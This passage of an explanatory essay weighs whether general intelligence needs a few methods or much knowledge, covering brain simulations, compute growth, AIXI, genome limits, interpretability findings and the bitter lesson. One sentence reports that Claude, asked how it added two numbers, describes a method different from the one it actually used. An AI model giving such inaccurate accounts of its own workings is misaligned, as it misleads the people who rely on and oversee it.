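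The simulated firing looked steady for a healthy brain at rest and irregular for one with epilepsy. The simulation couldn't learn because Feng and colleagues fixed every connection at the start, with strengths drawn at random. They left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough about how connections change across a whole brain. One way the program saves memory is by regenerating a connection from a random seed each time it needs it, which would be impossible if experience had altered the connection.

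Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex whom Tangermann quotes, says that people can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain." Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, is more hopeful and says that large networks do qualitatively different things from small ones. Both could be right, but so far the differences Diesmann has in mind are in patterns of activity, not in the ability to solve problems.

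### Networks that learned

In 2012, the year of IBM's largest simulation, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The network easily won that year's main image recognition contest. IBM's simulation of half a trillion neurons couldn't recognise anything, though it ran on Sequoia, which could do several thousand times as many operations per second as the two cards.

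Google trained a larger image network in the same year, with a billion connections and 16,000 processor cores. Its creators noted that the human visual cortex was still about a million times larger. Since then, training compute has grown enormously:

| System | Year | Training compute | Time a brain would need at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto image network | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 8 minutes |
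| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 300 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 years |

That is about a billionfold increase in thirteen years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, it listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but companies often keep these figures secret, so some 2026 models may well have used more. At a fivefold annual increase, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

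Very large training runs also became common. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. GPT-4 was the first above 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and more than 30 had reached that level by 2025. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to train, so a few together cost as much as Moravec wanted for his million chips, before adjusting for inflation.

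The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's signal-based range, then GPT-3's training took as much compute as a brain uses in about five weeks, and Grok 4's took as much as a brain uses in about 160 years. Training compute therefore passed the total a brain uses in its first twenty years some time between 2020 and 2023 on the central estimate, and by 2025 on the high one.

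The number of trained connections has grown much less. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1/570 of the brain's 100 trillion connections. In 2022 a Chinese group showed that a supercomputer could run the training procedure on a network with 174 trillion parameters, and compared this to the number of connections in a brain. But this tested the computer and did not produce a finished model of that size.

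### What the simulations imply for the hardware view

On the simplest version of the hardware view, a system with the computing power of a brain should soon show something like the intelligence of one. The simulations count against this. IBM's network had more neurons than a brain, and CerebroSim performed more operations per second than most estimates for the brain, yet neither could do anything a person would call intelligent. Much smaller networks did better when people designed their parts for particular jobs. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo built one such network, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons called Spaun. It could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and complete simple number patterns.

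Moravec could fairly reply that he wanted a large computer for trying out ways to solve problems, and that the brain simulations were mostly not used for this. They were also too slow to train. At the speed of IBM's 2012 simulation, giving the network one year of experience would have taken about 1,540 years. Even a real brain would not seem very intelligent if its connections were random and it had lived for only a few seconds.

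The success of the trained networks suggests that an effective way of learning matters more than the number of neurons, but it doesn't show that computing power is unimportant. That success came with a billionfold increase in training compute, so it supports Moravec's actual position much more strongly than the simulations undermine it.

The claim that nobody seriously tried before the 1990s is true of brain-sized systems. Minsky and Moravec wanted to build very large systems but didn't have the money, and the well-funded Fifth Generation project had a different goal. De Garis's 1993 project was the first funded project to aim for a system close to a brain in size, and Blue Brain was the first with a large budget. But Blue Brain and most of its successors were trying to understand brains, not to build machines that could do people's work. If a serious attempt at AI means training a machine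 with as much computation as a brain uses in growing up, the first attempts came only in the early 2020s.

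## Do mathematics and biology allow a short program to be intelligent?

The programs of 1957 to 1990 could not show whether a short program would be intelligent with a brain's computing power and years of experience to learn from. Mathematicians can study this question by assuming unlimited computing power, and biologists can study it by working out how much of its brain's design an animal inherits.

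### A perfect predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, found a general way to predict the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s. His method, which researchers now call Solomonoff induction, uses every computer program that could have produced the digits so far. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The prediction is whichever next digit has the greater total weight of programs producing it. After 01010101, the short programs that repeat "01" outweigh the longer ones that print these eight digits and then do something else, so the prediction is 0.

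This method learns quickly. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence. It starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the programs together have a weight of at most 1. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but never the program that generates the sequence. The total can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a program can describe essentially any conceivable natural environment.

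In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His model, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses each action as follows:

1. Take every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the actions so far, and weight it by its length as before.
2. For every possible plan up to some future date, work out the average total reward that these programs predict.
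3. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and start again.

Hutter's formula for all of this fits on one line. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) related both models to a few requirements on an agent's behaviour, such as rationality and consistency over time.

No computer can run AIXI. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains, it would have to examine infinitely many possible environments. Some programs also run forever without producing another digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter designed a computable version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. With a length limit of 1,000 bits, it still has more than 10³⁰¹ programs to consider.

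It is also unclear how good AIXI's behaviour would be. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) concedes that the results on its optimality don't yet "allay all doubts". In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of the programming language used to measure program length can make AIXI follow a useless policy forever.

AIXI shows that something like ideal intelligence can be defined very briefly, but this supports the few-methods view less than it may seem to. Perfect chess also has a short definition, which is to follow every line of play to the end, and that definition didn't help anyone write a good chess program. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* treats AIXI as a yardstick for practical systems, which seems about right.

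### Legg's theorem

Could a short program that computers can actually run be nearly as good a predictor? Shane Legg, a student of Hutter's who later co-founded DeepMind, studied this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). He measured the complexity of both sequences and predictors by the length in bits of the shortest program for them. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and still proved the following:

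A computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity greater than n minus a fixed constant.

The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor, ask it for the first digit, and write down the opposite. Show it that digit, ask for the next, and write down the opposite again. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step.
2. A program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a few lines that reverse its answers. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
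3. If the predictor learns everything up to complexity n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, because the predictor never learns it. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least nearly n.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits therefore needs about a million bits itself. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors must be complex, and that programs that learn to act must be too, because they have to predict rewards.

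Complexity in Legg's sense doesn't require many ideas, so his theorem doesn't by itself refute the few-methods view. He described a predictor only slightly longer than the theorem's minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts the next digit using one that matches the digits so far. Nearly all of its complexity lies in a single number, the count of those programs that print digits forever.

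Legg also proved that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth digit, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The program can fail only on sequences that keep exceeding this limit. At the hundredth digit the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. Weather, speech and other people's behaviour surely don't require this much computation, so the theorem hardly restricts what a short program could learn about the world.

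However, Legg's short program is far too slow to use, because it tries every program up to a certain length. His argument about reversed answers also applies to speed, so any fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. In practice, a good cipher quickly turns a short key into digits that look random to anyone without the key. But people can't predict those digits either, so a machine could match human intelligence without predicting them.

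Legg also proved that, for n above roughly 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He concluded that the search for very general predictors must become mainly experimental. His result has little bearing on the problems that Moravec and McCarthy worked on, because it depends on the same extremely slow sequences. It is therefore at most weak support for Moravec's experiments over McCarthy's search for principles.

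### How much a genome can hold

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and the human genome limits the size of its inherited design. Human DNA has about three billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it can carry two bits, for a total of at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most of this probably has nothing to do with the brain. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, or about 75 megabytes, and part of that is for building other organs.

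Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the genome with the brain's wiring. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could easily list every connection among its 302 neurons, but a human genome can contain only rules for growing the connections.

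The genome's size limits what a person is born with but not what an adult knows. One human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or six billion in ten minutes. Much of this is repetitive, but twenty years of it can still teach a person far more than DNA could store. The genome therefore fits Turing's idea of a child machine, which has a limited mechanism and learns a great deal. People are also unlikely to inherit common sense as a long list of facts, since 75 megabytes would allow only 20 bits for each of Cyc's 30 million assertions.

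Although 75 megabytes is small compared with a brain, it could hold a program of almost two million lines at 40 characters a line, which leaves room for thousands of separate inventions. *nanoGPT* has about 600 lines. A short design can also be very hard to find. Zador notes that evolution worked on countless quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

One objection to the whole calculation is that DNA does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg also contains proteins, membranes and chemical marks that affect which genes are active, and the embryo's development depends on all of them. *Constructive connectomics* partly answers this by pointing out that the information for wiring a brain, both genetic and epigenetic, is largely limited by what the fertilised egg can hold. Most of the egg's machinery is also much the same in a mouse, and some of it in yeast, so that machinery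 probably contains little that is specific to human thought.

The objection still has some force. AM showed that a program can be short because its programming language supplies much of what it needs. The chemistry of cells may similarly supply much of what the genome needs, and a programmer would have to write replacements for whatever parts of that chemistry matter to thinking. But the programmer wouldn't have to simulate the folding of every protein, just as an aircraft designer doesn't have to simulate the growth of feathers.

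*Constructive connectomics* also suggests how a small genome could guide so much wiring. As cells divide, related cells end up near one another with similar patterns of gene activity, and growing nerve fibres can follow the resulting gradients. Repeating the same types of cell saves further information. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 of a fruit fly's neurons into 8,453 types. Another group used these types to model large parts of the fly's visual system with only 734 adjustable numbers. The compression is impressive, but thousands of cell types in a fly don't suggest a simple design.

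### Inborn skills

Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that evolution favours innate skills because an animal that has to learn everything may not survive long enough to do so.

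A fish experiment supports the claim that wiring can develop without practice. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised zebrafish larvae in a drug that stopped their neurons from firing. Once the researchers washed the drug out, the fish could swim and responded correctly to moving patterns 75–90% of the time.

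Zador also proposed that the genome's small size is useful, because it forces evolution to compress whatever it passes on, which may favour general wiring rules over details that suit only one situation. He and his colleagues tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a neural network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as its genome, using the labels of any two neurons to produce the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, 500 times, and each time the large network started from the connections that the small one produced.

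With only 1,973 parameters, the small network could generate a large one that recognised 94% of digits without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. Complex skills can therefore fit into a small genome, at least when the task is this easy. The results for learning were weaker. A network for colour photographs started at a higher level but then improved no faster than usual, and the digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. Moving from photographs to house numbers worked better, and 92-fold compression kept all the benefit of earlier training.

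The procedure also differs from evolution because the small network copied what the large one had learned, whereas animals don't pass on learned connections in their genes. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) is more favourable to this line of research and cites several related methods that matched or improved on large networks trained from scratch.

Innate behaviour is a serious objection to the idea that brains begin as general-purpose learners. It is a weaker objection to building a short learning program, because a machine doesn't have to survive while it learns and could learn from data the behaviour that a spider inherits.

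### One learning method for the cortex?

If most of human intelligence came from one learning method, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would be the most likely place to find it. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* notes that almost all areas of the neocortex have the same six-layer structure, with fairly minor variations. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex consists of many similar circuits, and that its areas differ mainly in their connections to the rest of the brain.

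In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, the technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins popularised this as a claim that every area runs a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar "processing" function. The objection seems fair, because Mountcastle (1988), in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*, still listed as an open question whether modules in different areas carry out different operations.

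The best-known evidence for a common method comes from ferrets. Researchers at MIT removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex, in newborn ferrets. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed in response to sight. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that its cells responded to lines at particular angles and were as sharply tuned as cells in normal visual cortex. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way. In visual cortex, cells tuned to different angles form pinwheel patterns, and the rewired cortex had about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre.

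In a companion experiment, rewired ferrets responded to lights as lights, not sounds. They could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than normal ferrets. Mriganka Sur, who led the research, did not conclude that the cortex is infinitely adaptable. MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* (2000) quotes him saying that input does not "write on a blank slate".

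Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that cortical areas never take on truly new functions. They accept that the ferrets saw with their auditory cortex, but think it was applying a generic operation, signal detection, to a new input. This is a good argument against the idea that any area can learn to do anything. But it also partly supports the idea that cortical areas share a common method, because it implies that the areas for sight and hearing already did similar things.

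Other neuroscientists doubt that the cortex is so uniform. *The HOPX and BLBP landscape and gliogenic regions in developing human brain* calls the presumption outdated because regions differ in gene activity and development. These differences don't show that the regions learn by different rules. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* treats it as an open question whether a proposed standard circuit, which researchers worked out from the visual cortex of cats, is present across species.

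Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the whole brain would not be. The cerebellum and the hippocampus, which helps form memories, have circuits quite different from the cortex's. Zador's description of the hippocampus suggests how innate and learned parts can work together. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each map is learned.

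### Many mechanisms or a few insights

Marvin Minsky thought it was a mistake to look for one principle behind intelligence. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." His 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent. A child's agent for building a tower, for example, calls on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these call on simpler agents. Other agents settle conflicts, such as whether to go on playing or to eat.

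The variety of structures in the brain fits this picture fairly well, and the genome is large enough to describe them. If 75 megabytes described 400 different mechanisms, each description could be as long as about 4,700 lines of code. But the book offers few experiments, and nobody has built a generally intelligent machine by writing the agents one at a time. Minsky was also less opposed to general theories than the quotation suggests. Late in life he called the theory behind Solomonoff induction the most important discovery since Gödel's, and urged everyone to study it.

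In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog, mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. The answer depends partly on whether a few deep insights are enough to make a machine much more intelligent. Their posts are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help people build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much.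 The example gives his argument some support, but the team also lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, so a shortage of small insights may not have been its only problem.

Yudkowsky thought the arrival of human brains was a better comparison. People invented guns and spacecraft, although their brains had not been selected for inventing either. He took this as evidence that intelligence has deep general principles, since otherwise people would have needed a separate adaptation for each new field. Readers of the blog replied that human intelligence followed hundreds of millions of years of gradual improvement in animal brains, and that modern inventions also depended on culture that had accumulated over a long time.

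Hanson also thought that an intelligent machine would need a lot of content, and was much more hopeful about Cyc than Yudkowsky was. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and reports that Hanson had conceded at least part of the point by 2011. Hanson could still be right about how much content a machine needs, even if people can't write it all by hand.

Biology gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so the last step to human intelligence may have needed few new mechanisms. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, but it fits the hardware view equally well, since a human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. The earlier steps took far longer and may have required the many small innovations Hanson had in mind. AI researchers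 in 1956 had nothing like a mouse's brain to start from, so the speed of the last step doesn't show that a few insights would have been enough for them.

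## Do today's AI systems rest on a few ideas?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had no broadly capable AI system to examine when they debated in 2008, but several now exist. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, from November 2026, describes the leading models as excellent at complex mathematics, coding and science. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, in a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 70.3% for the model on the standard set-up.

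The models are still uneven. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slight variations. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, so vision is still a weak point, as it was in Moravec's day, though models now see far better than machines did then.

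### The ideas in a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a piece of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. The network gives a probability to every possible next token. In Karpathy's 200-line program, the training text is a list of about 32,000 first names, and each token is a single letter, except for one that marks where a name starts and ends. After "emm", a well-trained network should give "a" a high probability.

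Gradient descent improves the predictions. The program works out how a small increase in each parameter would change the error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. For example, if the error is a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.001 raises the error by 0.004, so the program lowers a. Backpropagation makes this practical by calculating the effects of all the parameters in one backward pass through the network.

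Attention lets the network use earlier tokens. For example, the network should continue "The dogs behind the old fence" with "are" rather than "is" because the verb agrees with "dogs", not "fence". The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the latest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, then averages the tokens' values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design built around this operation, and nearly all language models now use some version of it.

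Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own output. The network produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works especially well when a program can check the answers, such as by running tests on code.

This list of four ideas is slightly incomplete. Karpathy suggests building up his program in six versions. The first has no network and only counts how often each letter follows another. The later versions add a network trained by gradient descent, automatic calculation of the gradients, attention, more layers, and a better rule for updating the parameters. The version with attention also adds a way of marking each token's position and two techniques that make training more stable. None of the six includes reinforcement learning.

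The finished program trains in about a minute on a laptop. Training on 1,000 names raises the probability it gives to the correct next token from about 1 in 27, equivalent to guessing at random among 27 tokens, to about 1 in 11 (geometric averages). It then generates new names such as "kamon" and "karai".

### Code, parameters and data

Willison (2025) describes *nanochat*, a fuller system by Karpathy that includes a chat interface and every stage of training in about 8,000 lines of code. About $100 of rented computing time produces a model that can almost hold a coherent conversation. The table compares nanochat with two smaller programs and with Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta described in unusual detail in 2024.

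| System | Lines of code | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's shortest program | 200 | 4,192 | 32,033 names |
| *nanoGPT* | About 600 | 124 million | About 9 billion tokens |
| *nanochat*, $100 version | About 8,000 | 561 million | About 11 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Training code not published | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens |

Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An 8,000-line program takes up 320 kilobytes at 40 characters a line, so the parameters are about 2.5 million times larger. The training text is larger still, roughly 60 terabytes if a token averages four characters.

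The parameters hold a lot of specific knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) found that networks trained on invented biographies could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By that measure, the $100 model could hold about 1.1 billion bits. This is slightly more than Turing thought a machine would need for the imitation game, though the model converses too poorly to play it well.

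The same code also acquires different abilities from different text. Karpathy points out that his short program will invent city names or short poems if the user replaces the list of first names with examples of those. As with MYCIN, changing the knowledge changes what the program can do while the method stays the same, but Karpathy's program doesn't need anyone to write rules.

Large training runs need much more than the short programs contain. Engineers remove duplicates and poor-quality text from the data, decide how to divide the computing budget between a larger network and more text, and split the work among thousands of chips. They also have to deal with failures. Meta used up to 16,384 chips to train Llama 3.1 and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them.

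None of this changes the core algorithm, but whether anyone can afford to run it depends on many small improvements. The *nanochat* documentation records how long it takes to train a model as capable as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI took 168 hours in 2019. By the end of January 2026 the record was about three hours, and within a week it had fallen to 2.76, partly through less precise arithmetic and larger batches of text. Newer chips explain some of the sixtyfold speedup since 2019, but much of the rest came from the kind of small insight Hanson had in mind.

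### What researchers find inside trained networks

A short training program could in principle produce a network that uses a few general methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, have looked for such methods. Arithmetic is a good test because people already know short procedures for it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that the four language models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure or a memorised table of answers. A small share of the neurons in each layer did most of the arithmetic, and most of these followed crude rules. Given 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Each adds some weight to the answers that fit its rule, and 158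 ends up with the most.

Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimate the size of the answer while others work out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means it must be 95. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes a different method, according to Inc. Russia's report on the research. Inc. Russia also reports that Claude chooses rhyming words in advance when writing verse, so some of the network's heuristics concern more than the next word.

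Other researchers have found more order. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark examined some of the same models as Nikankin's group and found that they represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by rotation, much as adding three hours moves the hand of a clock. A neuron that reads off such a position could look like a separate heuristic, so the two results may partly describe the same mechanism. Some simple mechanisms also seem to have wide uses. A 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes "induction heads", parts of a network that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The paper explores whether they are the main way a model learns from examples in its prompt.

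In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that neural networks are much tidier than they look. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects pointed objects. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Using newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model but warns that the rise from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

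If Cammarata is right, the result supports the knowledge view at least as well as the few-methods view. Seventy per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons is about 215,000, and GPT-2 XL is small by today's standards. Many of the neurons' meanings presumably overlap, but a list of them would still be very long. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that the list would be complete, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

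Nobody has yet given a complete account of how a large model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, set out what remained unexplained. One popular approach looked for concepts in combinations of neurons, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different results from the same network. Later in 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

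This difficulty is only moderate evidence that there are many mechanisms. Researchers might be using poor tools to study something fairly simple, which is roughly what Cammarata thinks. But if a large model worked by half a dozen general procedures, people with access to every parameter would probably have found most of them by now.

### The bitter lesson

The part of a language model that people write therefore seems to fit the few-methods view, and the part that training produces seems to fit the knowledge view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recommended building AI in much this way in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in seventy years of research, general methods that can use ever more computation had far outperformed methods built on people's understanding of a problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson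 is bitter because researchers' own insights usually helped at first and later got in the way. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

Sutton wrote in "The Bitter Lesson" that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", though people sometimes cite the essay as if it claimed that intelligence is simple. He concluded that people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Turing's child machine would likewise start with a way to learn and acquire the rest, though Sutton expected the learning to take an enormous amount of computation.

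The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had not really stopped building in knowledge. They had designed the image networks of the time to treat an object the same way wherever it appeared in the picture, which the networks would otherwise have had to learn from data. His argument was fair in 2019 but has weakened since. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images did worse than the older design after training on about a million pictures, and better after training on 300 million.

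That result also illustrates what may be the best reply to Sutton, made by the machine learning researcher Max Welling in 2019. A Go program can generate as many practice games as it needs, but doctors may have only a few hundred records of a rare disease. Where data are scarce, built-in knowledge can still determine whether a system is useful. Language models avoided this problem because people had already written trillions of words. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models are an awkward example of his lesson because they draw so heavily on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

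The lesson is also much easier to apply in hindsight. The General Problem Solver was a general method that used search, but more computation would have helped it very little. Researchers can use Sutton's advice to narrow their choice of methods, but not to determine which general method will keep improving or how many failures to expect before finding it.

### Very small networks that solve puzzles

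Some reasoning needs few parameters. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, which describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters. The model starts with a rough answer to a puzzle and a set of working numbers, and passes them repeatedly through the same two layers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it revises the working numbers several times and then the answer. Reusing the layers lets a small network carry out a long calculation.

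She tested it on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, collections of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Her paper compared it with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a slightly earlier network of the same kind, and with large language models:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
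| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 16% | 1% |

A version of the network also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples and reshuffled copies of them. The language models in her comparison solved none.

These results are impressive for such a small network, but we can learn little from them about general intelligence. Each kind of puzzle needed its own trained network, which can't do anything else. For the grid puzzles, the training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, and the network learned a label for each puzzle, so a new puzzle would require more training. Crude methods also work better on ARC-AGI-1 than its designers hoped. *François Chollet on why LLMs won’t scale to AGI* notes that trying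 large numbers of candidate programs had scored up to 50% years earlier.

Training for the grid puzzles also took a fair amount of computation. It ran for about three days on four H100 chips, which at full speed would be about 10²¹ FLOP, close to the figure for training the smallest GPT-2. Large models have since scored far higher, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

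CompressARC, an even smaller system published by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu in 2025, avoids one of these limits. It has about 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of that puzzle alone, an idea related to Solomonoff induction. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

A grid puzzle contains nearly everything the solver needs, whereas answering a question about medicine or a joke requires outside facts. The small networks therefore suggest that reasoning can be compact when it needs little knowledge, but they don't show that reasoning and knowledge can be separated in the same way for ordinary problems.

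### Carmack and Chollet on the length of the program

Two well-known programmers think that AGI will be a short program. John Carmack, the lead programmer of *Doom* and *Quake*, said so in an August 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *John Carmack*. He thought the code would likely be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. He also bet that fewer than six key insights were still missing, and said each would probably fit on the back of an envelope.

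François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, gave a lower figure on a Y Combinator podcast from around the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, he believes that AGI might be a program of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base, and he expects it by about 2030. Chollet is predicting only the length of the general machinery, much as Lenat and Feigenbaum did, and his figure doesn't include the knowledge base.

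He also wants different machinery. He has described language models as storing "millions of useful mini-programs", which they fetch and apply but can't readily adapt to anything new. His laboratory, Ndea, wants to replace networks of adjustable numbers with the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. The Decoder describes a planned system that assembles each program from a library of building blocks and adds new blocks as it solves more problems. This resembles what Lenat wanted from Eurisko, and it faces the same combinatorial explosion. Chollet hopes that neural networks can guide the search, but according to Summify's account, the approach has only a 10–15% chance of success.

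Both statements are opinions, and both men have founded companies to pursue AGI, so they have reasons to be hopeful. The line counts are believable. Karpathy's 8,000 lines cover every stage of building a simple chatbot, though they rely on far longer libraries. Carmack's bet on the number of missing insights is harder to assess. Since 2022, one of the largest improvements has come from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. That idea is short enough to write on an envelope, but making it work took a large model that had already learned from trillions of words.

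## Could today's methods have worked on the computers of 1960 to 2000?

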